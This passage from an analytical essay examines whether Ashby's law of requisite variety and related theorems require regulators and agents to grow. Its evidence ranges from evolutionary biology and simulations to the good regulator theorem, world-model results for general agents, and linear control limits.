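The push for continued growth therefore has to come from rivals. If a predator acquires a new way to hunt, its prey faces a new disturbance and gains from a new way to escape, which in turn disturbs the predator. Heylighen connected this with the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen principle, that a system must keep developing merely to maintain its fitness relative to the systems it evolves with. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (Edelman, 2026) quotes a similar thought from a notebook Charles Darwin kept in 1838–39. Darwin saw no necessary tendency for simple animals to become complicated, but thought that perhaps all had done so "from the new relations caused by the advancing complexity of others".

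Heylighen's example from human life is the one closest to the claim that regulators gather resources. He wrote that "individuals and organizations tend to gather more knowledge and more resources", because this widens the range of actions they can take and helps them cope with problems. If the people you work or compete with become more knowledgeable and resourceful, you have to do the same to keep up. He saw the result as an ever faster race for knowledge and better tools. A bakery has a reason to buy a delivery van when a competing bakery buys one, and much less reason when it is the only bakery in town. The example also assumes that resources bring new responses, which is not part of the theorem. A first van lets the bakery respond in new ways, but a second identical van may only let it do more of the same.

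Whether such feedback leads to endless growth depends on its strength, for which Heylighen gave no figure. Suppose each of two rivals would settle at 10 responses if it faced only the weather, and each response one rival has makes it worthwhile for the other to have half a response more, on average. Starting at 10 each, they go to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and level off at 20. If each response makes one more worthwhile for the other, they go to 20, 30, 40 and never stop. If it makes 1.2 more worthwhile, they go to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, with larger steps each time. Only in this last case is there growth "with an increasing speed". Rivals in the first case also influence each other, but their repertoires only double.

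### A rising maximum and a general trend

Heylighen offered the history of life as evidence for growth. The first organisms were simple, and the most complex ones alive today are far more complex than any that lived two billion years ago. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, found no serious author who denied this. The explanation is disputed, and Miconi used the palaeontologist Daniel McShea's distinction between driven and passive trends. A trend is driven if lineages in general have a bias towards higher values, and passive if they have no general bias and spread out, perhaps away from a lower limit.

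A small calculation shows how a passive trend works. Sixteen lineages start at complexity level 1, the lowest possible for a living thing. In each period, half of the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Period | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
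| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

The maximum rises from 1 to 5 and the average more than doubles, although no lineage is more likely to go up than down, except at the lower limit. The simplest level still has the most lineages at the end, just as bacteria and similar cells outnumber everything else on Earth. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould used this abundance of bacteria to argue against a general drive towards complexity. Heylighen replied that the argument depends on starting the count at living things, because if we start with molecules, the spread of bacteria is itself a large increase in complexity. The reply works against an argument from averages, but the spread of bacteria doesn't show that bacterial lineages tend to become more complex.

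We have to look at lineages well above the lower limit to tell the two kinds of trend apart, and count whether complexity increases more often than it decreases. Examples of increase are not enough, because an equal or greater number of decreases might offset them, as McShea (1996) pointed out in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*. Many parasites have lost parts, for example, and vertebrates have lost skull bones. McShea reviewed biologists' reasons for expecting an increase, including the greater efficiency of organisms with more specialised parts, and wrote that none had "any solid empirical support". For animals as a whole, he found good evidence of a trend in only one of four types of complexity, and only early in their history.

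### The backbones of mammals

McShea had made such a count in 1993, using vertebrae because they are repeated parts that can be compared. He took six kinds of measurements of the backbones of about 30 modern mammals, including squirrels, giraffes, whales and camels, and compared them with those of their ancestors. He counted a lineage as more complex if the descendant's vertebrae differed more from one another, or were arranged more irregularly, than the ancestor's. Pobojewski reported for the University of Michigan, in *Evolution may not mean more complexity, researcher says*, that most lineages showed no significant change, and that the few that changed were as likely to have become less complex as more complex.

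With about 30 lineages, the study could have missed a weak bias. In a later fossil study, *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) tested seven hypotheses using extinct relatives from the line that led to mammals. They rejected a random walk and a uniform upward trend in favour of increases in distinct steps. The Stephanie Pierce Lab links the major steps to rises in aerobic capacity, the rate at which an animal can use oxygen. The first step occurred in the cynodonts, early forerunners of mammals, and another in the northern placental mammals. This pattern suggests that a more active way of life created new demands, and that lineages stopped becoming more complex once they had met them.

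Vertebrae are only indirect evidence about Ashby's law, because a more varied backbone does not necessarily give an animal more responses to danger. Heylighen distinguished the complexity of a body's structure from the complexity of its behaviour, and his argument from requisite variety concerns behaviour. He thought that more complex behaviour seemed to require a more complex structure, but left the matter for later work.

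### Evolution with natural selection switched off

Computer simulations can study behaviour more directly, and they can compare evolution with and without natural selection, which fossils cannot do. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, ran both versions in Polyworld, a program in which simulated creatures called agents move around a flat world and eat, mate and fight. Each agent has a small neural network, whose size and wiring depend on its genes. Almost everything an agent does uses energy, which it regains by eating food or by killing and eating other agents. The world held between 90 and 300 agents and had two food patches, one with 80 per cent of the food. A network could have up to 217 neurons and 45,584 connections. Each run lasted 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations.

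Yaeger made a matched run without selection for each of ten ordinary runs. Whenever an agent died in the ordinary run, the program killed an agent at random in the matched one, and whenever two agents had offspring, it bred two at random. Births, deaths and mutations therefore occurred at the same rate in both, but in the matched run an agent's behaviour had no effect on its survival. Yaeger then measured the complexity of activity in the agents' networks. His measure is high when the neurons do different things but share a lot of information.

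At first, complexity rose faster with selection than without it, because the starting agents behaved too simply to keep up their numbers and had to improve or die out. By about step 4,000, some fifty generations in, the difference between the two sets of runs was no longer statistically significant. By about step 7,000, the matched runs without selection had caught up, and they then overtook the ordinary runs, where average complexity had levelled off. Yaeger's explanation was that a "good enough" solution had spread through the population, and that natural selection then weeded out most changes to it. The agents had also divided themselves between the two food patches roughly in proportion to the food by about step 4,000, and this division changed little after step 7,000.

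The levelling off is awkward for the growth view. Yaeger had made neurons and connections use no energy, so energy use does not explain why complexity stopped rising. The agents also competed for food with evolving rivals that could kill them, and Heylighen expected growth to accelerate under that condition. However, in several runs a better network appeared later and spread, and complexity rose to a new plateau. Polyworld was also simple, with seven possible behaviours and two fixed food patches. Yaeger suspected that complexity would keep rising in a world that kept producing new niches, but he had not yet tested this.

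Yaeger also bred agents for complexity itself, choosing as parents those with the most complex neural activity. Complexity reached about 0.9 on his scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 at the end of the ordinary and matched runs. In the early generations, most of these agents spun in tight circles and ignored food, and even when complexity was near its peak they did not look for it. Like the coin-tossing heater, they had plenty of activity, but it was not matched to the disturbances they faced.

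### Complexity that grows without being useful

In a 2026 review, Edelman, a psychologist at Cornell University, concluded that rising complexity is a general tendency of evolution, though not a universal law. Edelman described three mechanisms behind it, two of which work even when complexity brings no advantage.

The first is the accumulation of random changes. If an animal starts with a row of identical vertebrae and mutations alter each one separately, the vertebrae will gradually diverge. McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon called this the zero-force evolutionary law, because it describes what happens when selection and other forces are absent. Yimeng Li, who has studied mammal backbones, makes the same point in the University of Bath's *New study shows how mammals have evolved complexity over time*. Li adds that selection can also act in the opposite direction, as in blind burrowing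 and cave animals.

Another mechanism depends on the number of possible arrangements. Edelman's example uses strings of three letters, each A or B. Of the eight possible strings, only ABA and BAB never have the same letter twice in a row. Changing a random letter in either of these always gives one of the other six, but changing a random letter in one of the six gives ABA or BAB only a third of the time. Under repeated random changes, the string therefore spends most of its time in the larger group. That group is also more complex by Edelman's measure, since it contains three kinds of adjacent pair (AA, AB and BB) and the smaller group contains only one. Similarly, an evolving system may drift towards complexity because there are more ways to be complex.

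The remaining mechanism depends on selection and resembles a ratchet. The biologists Peter Saunders and Mae-Wan Ho argued in 1976 that removing a random part from a well-adapted organism will almost always do harm, whereas adding a part may help. Heylighen also used this argument to explain why evolution seldom simplifies a design radically. It explains why organisms keep parts they have gained, as humans keep the appendix, but it doesn't show that they needed to gain them.

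None of these mechanisms requires a shortage of regulatory variety, so an increase in complexity alone is not evidence that Ashby's law caused it. Biologists who follow McShea count the different parts of a system regardless of what they do. McShea noted that by this measure a demolished car is as complex as a working one. Ashby's law concerns only responses that match disturbances, which a heap of varied parts does not have.

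### Lineages that became simpler

Some lineages have lost complexity and prospered. Miconi gives the example of dust mites, which have lost much of their digestive system, including the stomach, and have to eat the same piece of food several times. Certain tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils are a more extreme case. They spread between animals by contact, and their cells are genetically similar to one another and different from their hosts. These cells descend from mammal cells and now live as single-celled parasites. The dog tumour lineage is at least several centuries old. Viruses may have a similar history, but biologists disagree about whether they descend from more complex organisms or from pieces of their hosts' DNA.

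Heylighen had a good explanation of why parasites can be simple. A complex host keeps its own temperature and chemistry steady, so the parasite inside it faces few disturbances and needs few responses, as we would expect from Ashby's law. The host then evolves defences, which are new disturbances for the parasite, and an arms race may follow. Heylighen cited the suggestion that HIV overcomes the body because it mutates so fast that the immune system runs out of different antibodies. In that case, though, the variety is in the population of viruses, and each virus remains simple.

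Miconi went further and attacked the use of Ashby's law itself. The law applies when an organism has to counter changes to hold some variable steady, but a lineage can also stop depending on the variable or tolerate the changes. Birds and mammals actively control their body temperature. Insects mostly don't, and they far exceed both groups in range, diversity and total mass. Insects have widened the acceptable set in the requirement formula. If, for example, a mammal survived only within a 3-degree range of body temperature and an insect within a 30-degree range, the insect would need log₂ 10, or about 3.3, fewer bits of response to the same weather.

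Miconi concluded that "Adaptation is simply not a problem of control in Ashby's sense". This goes too far, because an insect still has to keep its water content and much else within limits, and Ashby's account of survival covers that. Miconi also argued that beetles, though simpler than chimpanzees, can survive more situations. But beetles are hundreds of thousands of species, whereas chimpanzees are one, so the comparison does not show that any one beetle can survive more situations than a chimpanzee.

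Miconi has a stronger objection to the arms-race argument, which assumes that the best response to a more complex opponent is to become more complex. In computer experiments where programs evolve against each other, simple opponents often defeat complex ones by exploiting a weak point, or the rivals get stuck or repeat a short cycle of strategies. Miconi accepted that some rivalries have led to greater complexity. In primates, the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, correlates with the size of the social group but not with diet, foraging or range. A large brain uses so much energy that it is unlikely to have evolved by accident. This is some of the best evidence for Heylighen's claim about rivals, and it comes from animals whose most difficult disturbances are caused by one another.

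### What remains of a general push

Heylighen wrote that viruses, snails and mosses have reached a good trade-off point and will keep their present complexity as long as their environment does not place more complex demands on them. But a race among only some lineages is enough to raise the complexity of the whole ecosystem.

This reply saves the theory from its counterexamples. But if we infer that mosses have reached their trade-off point from the fact that they stopped growing, then the theory fits both lineages that grow and lineages that don't, and we cannot use it to predict which will grow. To predict this, we would have to locate the trade-off point independently, by estimating the advantages and disadvantages of an additional response for a moss. Heylighen offered no way to do this. His statement elsewhere in the paper that evolution will tend to increase complexity "irreversibly"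 is also hard to reconcile with trade-off points at which whole groups of organisms stop growing.

Undirected change away from a lower limit would also raise the maximum, so Ashby's law is not needed to explain the rise. The law is needed for the narrower claim that a regulator below its trade-off point gains from more variety, and that rivals that respond to its gains can keep it below that point. The source of the disturbances therefore matters more than their number, since burglars learn to open new locks but frosts do not change when someone installs a better thermostat.

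Even in a race, natural selection enlarges a lineage's repertoire by replacing less capable animals with more capable ones over many generations. No individual snail tries to acquire new responses. People and organisations do, but they can recognise that they lack something, find out what would supply it and act to get it. Heylighen's example relies on these abilities, which a system does not gain simply by needing more variety.

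## The view that the law limits only what a regulator must know

On the knowledge view, Ashby's law requires only that a regulator can tell disturbances apart well enough to match its responses to them. A regulator that has to cope with more situations must know more about them, but it does not need more equipment.

Ashby did much to start this line of thought. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anyone who builds a successful regulator has to build a model of what it regulates, whereas engineers had treated modelling as one method among several. They also argued that if an animal's survival depends on its brain as a regulator, the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, and that experimenters could look for these models.

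### The good regulator theorem

In the theorem, the system to be regulated is in one of several states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator may respond to a given state in the same way every time or choose at random among several responses. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The simplest optimal regulator makes no random choices, so it follows a mapping, a rule that assigns one response to each state.

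The theorem's real content is that a regulator never needs randomness to be optimal. Suppose that mild, cold and frosty days are equally likely. A regulator keeps a room comfortable on mild and cold days. On frosty days it tosses a coin between low heat, which leaves the room chilly, and high heat, which makes it comfortable. The room is then comfortable 5/6 of the time and chilly 1/6 of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a case with the same probabilities. The proof has four steps:

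1. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another, as on frosty days here.
2. One of the two outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. Here it is "comfortable".
3. If the regulator always chooses the response that leads to the commoner outcome, the probabilities become more uneven, and the entropy falls. Here it falls from 0.65 bits to zero. So a regulator that gets two different outcomes in the same state is not optimal.
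4. If two responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random does no harm, but it is needless. Dropping one of them leaves a single response for each state.

The third step favours the more common outcome, wanted or not. If the room were chilly on mild and cold days, the same reasoning would have the regulator make it chilly on frosty days too. Conant and Ashby measured success by entropy alone, so their "good" regulator, like the always-wrong controller in Touchette and Lloyd's two-state example, can score well while producing an unwanted outcome.

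### The gap between the theorem and its title

A mapping from states to responses can be very crude. In a room so well insulated that low heat gives the same temperature in all weather, a heater that always stays on low is a simplest optimal regulator. It maps every state to the same response, and nothing in it corresponds to the weather. The theorem also does not explain how a regulator learns the state, because it assumes that the regulator has perfect information about it. The theorem does not cover every good regulator either, since Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators are not models and called these "unnecessarily complex".

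Conant and Ashby settled on a weak definition of a model, in which the regulator's actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping", after looking for a better one. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, a subway map that gets only the connections right, and an electrical network that imitates the flow of groundwater in Arizona. The examples differ only by degrees, and they found no natural boundary between models and other things. They remarked that one could apparently make almost any assertion true, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions.

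Later writers have often relied on the title of the 1970 paper. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), Alicea, Hough and colleagues take the result to mean that every good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system, and they describe a one-to-one relation between the states of the two. The theorem does not require this. A regulator can respond to six kinds of weather with three heater settings, or with one.

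The thermostat is an awkward case for Conant and Ashby's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In the discussion under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a reader objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature "without modelling or learning anything". Conant and Ashby thought such error-controlled devices primitive compared with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain produces more heat when the blood cools, but the cow's skin also senses cold air before the blood cools, so its brain temperature rises without falling first. They still thought that the theorem covered error control, and a thermostat does pass their test, but only because the test is so weak that it is enough for "too cold" always to lead to "on".

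They note that if the probabilities of the system's states change slowly, the best mapping changes with them, so the regulator needs a model that varies over time. That model need not get larger. For example, a heating controller can replace its winter rule with a summer rule of the same length.

### Wentworth's repair

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the 1970 paper might have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he had seen. He repaired the theorem in two stages.

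In the first stage, the regulator no longer sees the system's state, only some evidence about it, and it tries to get the best result on average. If two pieces of evidence imply the same probabilities for the system's states, they pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it had worked out the probabilities and then forgotten the evidence. A regulator that looked up its response in a long list could behave identically, so this result doesn't show what goes on inside the regulator. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators that minimise entropy, and makes the same reservation.

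The second stage does constrain the regulator's internal state, by requiring it to remember. The regulator first receives evidence and stores something about it. Later it learns which task it has to do, and it must act on what it stored. For example, a caretaker hears one of four equally likely forecasts each evening and leaves a note for a colleague who starts work at dawn and never hears the forecast. Forecasts A and B both mean a 10 per cent chance of frost, C means 50 per cent and D means 90 per cent.

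If the colleague's only task is to decide whether to preheat the building, which is worth doing when the chance of frost is above 30 per cent, a note of "yes" or "no" is enough, and it carries 1 bit. Suppose the colleague may instead have to decide whether to cover the plants, which is worth doing above 70 per cent. The note must then also distinguish C from D, so the caretaker needs three different notes, which carry 1.5 bits on average. Further tasks that depend on frost would require no more information, because the three notes already give the exact probability. Recording the forecast itself would take 2 bits, and the extra half-bit would only distinguish A from B, which makes no difference to any of the tasks.

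Wentworth proved the general version of this. The smallest memory that allows the best decision in every task corresponds exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, under four conditions:

1. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to keep the first part until it decides.
3. Keeping information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
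4. The later tasks are varied enough that, for any two different sets of probabilities, at least one task has different best decisions.

The fourth condition matters most, because a regulator with a single task may need to keep almost no information, and each new task can force it to preserve another distinction. Without the third condition, the regulator could keep everything it had seen, which would be enough for good decisions but would hardly be a model.

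Once the notes in the example give the probability of frost, they need to grow only if a task depends on something else, such as wind or rain. In Wentworth's theorem, a greater variety of goals increases the memory a regulator needs only until the regulator holds the relevant probabilities about the system.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute to a regulator

Most simple regulators do not meet Wentworth's conditions. Researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, have made many devices that perform their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that applies to these devices too.

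In this set-up, an agent and its environment each have a set of states. At each step, the agent acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer marks certain combinations of agent state and environment state as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside.

For example, a thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 21 °C by switching on when it reads 19 and off when it reads 21. The room warms by one degree per step while the thermostat is on and cools by one degree per step while it is off. The thermostat and room then cycle through four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer who knows these combinations can tell that the room is at 19 or 20 when the thermostat is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

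The observer can treat these as the thermostat's beliefs, and they change as a reasoner's beliefs should. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20 and turns on the heat expects 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches off, and the belief that goes with "off" includes 21. That belief no longer records that the reading ruled out 20, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget what it does not need. They proved that every good regulator can be interpreted this way. The beliefs read off from the set always change consistently if and only if the pair can never leave the set.

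The theorem covers every regulator because the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in an acceptable position, but this belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue and witness until only one suspect remains. Virgo and colleagues place many artificial-life agents between the two. They also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as good, and which set of combinations to use, so two observers may attribute different beliefs to the same device.

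This removes much of the support for the claim that successful regulation needs a rich model. When an agent succeeds at a fixed task, we can conclude only that someone could describe it as having suitable beliefs. The doorstop's belief takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits of internal state, and the thermostat's takes 1 bit. An argument for a large internal model needs a premise beyond success, such as the variety of conditions or goals the regulator must handle.

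### What an agent must know to adapt to changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind studied agents that keep making good decisions across a variety of changes to their environment. They described the environment as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. A change might fix one variable, shift its values or do either some of the time. The agent learns what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one.

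They proved that, in almost all such environments, an agent with zero regret under every change of this kind must have learned the true causal model. Anyone who observed its decisions under all the changes could reconstruct which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The model covers every variable that affects the agent's success, including those the agent cannot observe, and no others.

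A simple case shows how the reconstruction works. Suppose that preheating a building is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 30 per cent. To find the chance of frost that an agent's decisions imply, an experimenter tells the agent that the weather will take its normal course with probability *q* and will otherwise be frost-free. The chance of frost is then *q* times the normal chance. The experimenter lowers *q* from 1 and notes where the agent stops preheating. If it stops at *q* = 0.5, the normal chance is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. An agent without this information in some form would stop at the wrong point.

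An agent with small regret may stop a little too early or too late. If it stops between *q* = 0.45 and *q* = 0.55, the experimenter can conclude only that the chance is between about 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt proved that when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for decisions with small regret.

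The proof makes the demanding assumptions that the agent copes with changes to every variable in the environment and that its decision does not influence the variables that determine its success. The second assumption holds for a weather forecaster but not for a heating controller. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to agents that act on their environment, and thought that agents robust to fewer changes would have less complete models.

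### What an agent must know to pursue many goals

In a second theorem, the environment stays the same and the goals vary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, in *General agents contain world models*. The agent sees the current state, which together with its action fixes the probability of each next state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

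A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of all these probabilities. They proved that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its actions can recover each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot facing a sticky door can step left and then aim for the door to open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or step right and then aim for it to open more than *k* times. Its first step shows which goal it treats as more likely to succeed. If it steps right for every *k* below 70 and left from 70 upwards, the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes.

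The bound also gives an idea of how much information the agent's behaviour must contain. An error of at most ε divides the range from 0 to 1 into about 1/(2ε) distinguishable values, which take log₂(1/(2ε)) bits. For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the results are:

| Goal depth | Largest error | Bits per probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 4.4 |
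| 10,000 | 0.0075 | 6.1 |

Increasing the number of subgoals in a goal tenfold adds only about 1.7 bits to the precision of each probability. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has at most 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. At 6 bits each, that is 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them, but the average error in the estimated probabilities still fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of subgoals, as in the formula.

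Raising the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the largest error the bound allows by only a third, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must contain an accurate model. But an agent may ignore some very rare events. If an action leads to a certain state once in 100,000 times, the agent can be wrong about that probability by a large factor and still satisfy the bound.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Even if it always makes the best choice, nobody can recover any probability from its behaviour, even roughly. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a thermostat, which has one goal and reacts to the latest reading. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows only that their behaviour contains the information in a model, not that they use a model to plan.

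An agent needs to know more to cope with changes in its environment than with changes of goal. Suppose one variable instantly influences another. The agent can pursue any goal in the usual conditions if it knows which combinations of the two tend to occur. If someone interferes with one of them, the agent must also know which causes which, since changing an effect does not change its cause.

Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that do not see the whole state and to agents that act partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. Random choices make the recovered model less accurate, but the agent still needs one. Cifuentes also showed that the theorem needs only a smaller and simpler range of goals. *What Capable Agents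 Must Know* (2026) proves a related result for agents that do well on average at prediction tasks, rather than on every goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers agents that have to work out their task from experience and so must keep what they know about the world in memory.

### Exact requirements in linear control

Control engineers have proved more exact results for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. One is the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that completely cancels a certain type of disturbance, even when the system's properties vary slightly, must contain a mechanism that can generate disturbances of that type. For example, a room might lose heat at a constant but unknown rate. If the heater's power is proportional to the error, the gap between the target and the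 actual temperature, the room settles a little below the target, because the heater would shut off if the error were zero. A controller that adds up past errors keeps raising the power until the error is zero, then keeps the power at that level. Its running total serves as a model of the heat loss, and that one stored number is enough however long the loss continues. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), no complete counterpart with the same guarantees is generally available for nonlinear systems.

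The other result is the data-rate theorem, which concerns how quickly a controller must receive information. Touchette and Lloyd's minimum of 1 bit per step, for a system whose errors double at each step, is too little if the system also receives random pushes. Suppose that the interval of uncertainty has length L, and that a sensor reports which of *m* equal parts of it the system is in. By the next step, that part has doubled and a random push has added up to *w*, so the new length is

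2L/m + w.

With two parts, the interval grows by *w* at every step. With three parts (1.58 bits) it settles at 3*w*, and with four parts (2 bits) it settles at 2*w*. Higher rates give tighter control, but the interval never becomes shorter than *w*, because the latest push always comes after the latest reading.

At each step, a general linear system multiplies deviations in different directions by factors called eigenvalues. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the smallest sufficient capacity as the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the eigenvalues greater than 1 in size. A system that doubles one kind of deviation and quadruples another therefore needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step. Deviations that die out by themselves add nothing to this requirement, however many kinds there are. *The necessity and sufficiency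 of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that each growing deviation still requires its own reliable stream of messages when the channel is noisy.

The required rate does not rise with time. If errors double at each step, a controller must receive more than a million bits over a million steps, but it can discard each reading after acting on it, so the same channel and small memory are enough throughout.

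### The number of parameters in a neural network

The last result, about neural networks, comes closest to a law under which internal size must keep growing. To fit *n* training examples exactly, a network normally needs about *n* parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if the fit is also to be smooth, so that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, the network needs about *n* × *d* parameters, where *d* is the number of values in each input. For 10,000 pictures of 1,000 pixels each, this is 10 million parameters instead of 10,000.

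With *p* parameters, the steepest slope of the fitted function is at least about √(nd/p). A network with only 10,000 parameters that fits these pictures would be about √1,000 ≈ 32 times as steep as a smooth one, and a slight change to a picture might completely change its answer. A controller that overreacts like this to tiny differences in its readings is not robust.

The theorem assumes that the data are noisy and spread out in a certain way in many dimensions, and that the parameters are not extremely large. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound, about √(n/p), for any data within a bounded region. They also found a case where adding parameters does not help. If 10,000 points fill a 1-by-1 square, neighbouring points are about 1/100 apart. If noise makes the values of two neighbours differ by 1, any function that fits both has a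 slope of about 100 between them, however large the network. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have since extended the original law to a broad family of training objectives, including the common ones for classification.

Under this law, the number of parameters a network needs to fit its examples smoothly rises in proportion to the number of examples. But the requirement comes from reproducing the noise in each example, which a regulator usually has no reason to do. A controller that has recorded 10,000 winter nights needs the general relation between outdoor temperature and heat loss, which may take only a few numbers to describe, and should ignore the random errors in each night's readings.

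### How much has to be inside

The minimum internal size depends on what the regulator must do. For a single fixed task it may be zero, as with the doorstop. For many goals in a fixed environment, it rises to the size of a model of that environment, and the model slowly becomes more precise as the goals get longer. The size grows faster if the environment becomes larger. A complete table of transition probabilities for 1,000 states and 5 actions has 1,000 × 5 × 1,000 = 5 million entries, and doubling the number of states makes it 20 million. But regularities in the environment, which are constraints in Ashby's sense, reduce the size needed. For example, one formula for how fast a room cools can replace thousands of entries.

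None of these theorems involves acquiring energy, money or equipment. The set of available actions is fixed from the start, and nothing in the proofs requires the agent to enlarge itself. Richens and colleagues come closest when they remark that in domains too hard to model in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it operates. This means acquiring information from outside, at a speed limited by how fast the agent can interact with its environment. A general agent's model may include how to obtain money or fuel, if these are part of its environment, but knowing how to get them is different from having a reason to.

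Supporters of the growth view can reply that a regulator that needs more knowledge also needs more resources, because memory and computation are themselves resources. Wentworth's third condition already assumes that keeping information uses resources. A table with 20 million entries takes up four times as much hardware as one with 5 million. On this view, a system expected to handle an ever larger part of the world will need ever more storage for its model and ever more processing to use it.

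The reply is correct about what a model is made of, but it shows only that enough hardware must exist. The builder can install that hardware before the system starts work, as a thermostat's maker installs its one switch. The system then needs more hardware only if someone widens its task or the environment keeps producing situations that the existing model does not cover.

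## The view that a fixed regulator can be enough

On the fixed-requirement view, a task sets a finite minimum size for its regulator, and a regulator that has reached it need not grow while the task stays the same. Ashby's best support for this view is in the chapter that gives three remedies for an overstretched regulator: lowering its standards, enlarging it, or finding a constraint in the disturbances. An organism that finds none of them dies, which he called "an extremely common outcome". He wrote that enlargement must never be forgotten but said he would give it "no detailed consideration", apparently because it was obvious, so the remark is not an argument against growth. He did, however, go on to explain how a regulator can succeed without growing.

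### Choosing what to regulate

Ashby held that the variety of the disturbances, not size in itself, makes a system hard to regulate. Variety usually increases with size, because each extra part may be in an unexpected state and may expose the system to outside events. The same design of thermostat can regulate a bedroom or a concert hall, but a single thermostat can't regulate a hundred flats, each with its own windows.

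If a regulator's channel capacity is fixed, the law puts an absolute limit on how much it can regulate, however it is rearranged internally. People can still choose where to use that capacity. In Ashby's examples, an ecologist may decide to control viral infections rather than bacterial ones, and a psychotherapist has to decide which symptoms to neglect.

Suppose three rooms each face eight kinds of disturbance, or 3 bits each, and a single controller can supply 6 bits of matched responses. It can hold two rooms steady and leave the third unregulated, or it can use 2 bits on each room, so each room will vary between at least two temperatures (8/4 = 2). If the occupants are happy with either temperature, 6 bits may be enough for a task that seemed to need 9.

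Lowering standards can be easy, since someone who accepts any temperature needs no heating, but working out which outcomes matter is harder. *Design for Dynamic Fitness* (2026), a paper on urban water systems, applies Ashby's law to the institutions that run them and notes that not all variety in the environment is equally important. It compares two institutions, one with a wider range of responses than the other. In a simple enough environment, both have more responses than they need, so the one with fewer loses nothing by not adding more. The comparison is theoretical, and the paper also allows that an institution could handle greater complexity by improving its information and adding a few well-chosen responses.

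### Constraint and repetition

If a regulator cannot grow and its owner will not accept worse outcomes, then according to Ashby it can succeed only if the disturbances are constrained. Suppose each of ten offices in a building can be too cold, comfortable or too warm. If the offices vary independently, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or about 16 bits, and every office seems to need its own control. But the caretaker may learn from records that all ten warm up and cool down together with the weather. Then only three combinations occur, or 1.6 bits, and one valve on the boiler is enough. If one office also gets afternoon sun on its own, there are nine combinations, and the building needs a second valve.

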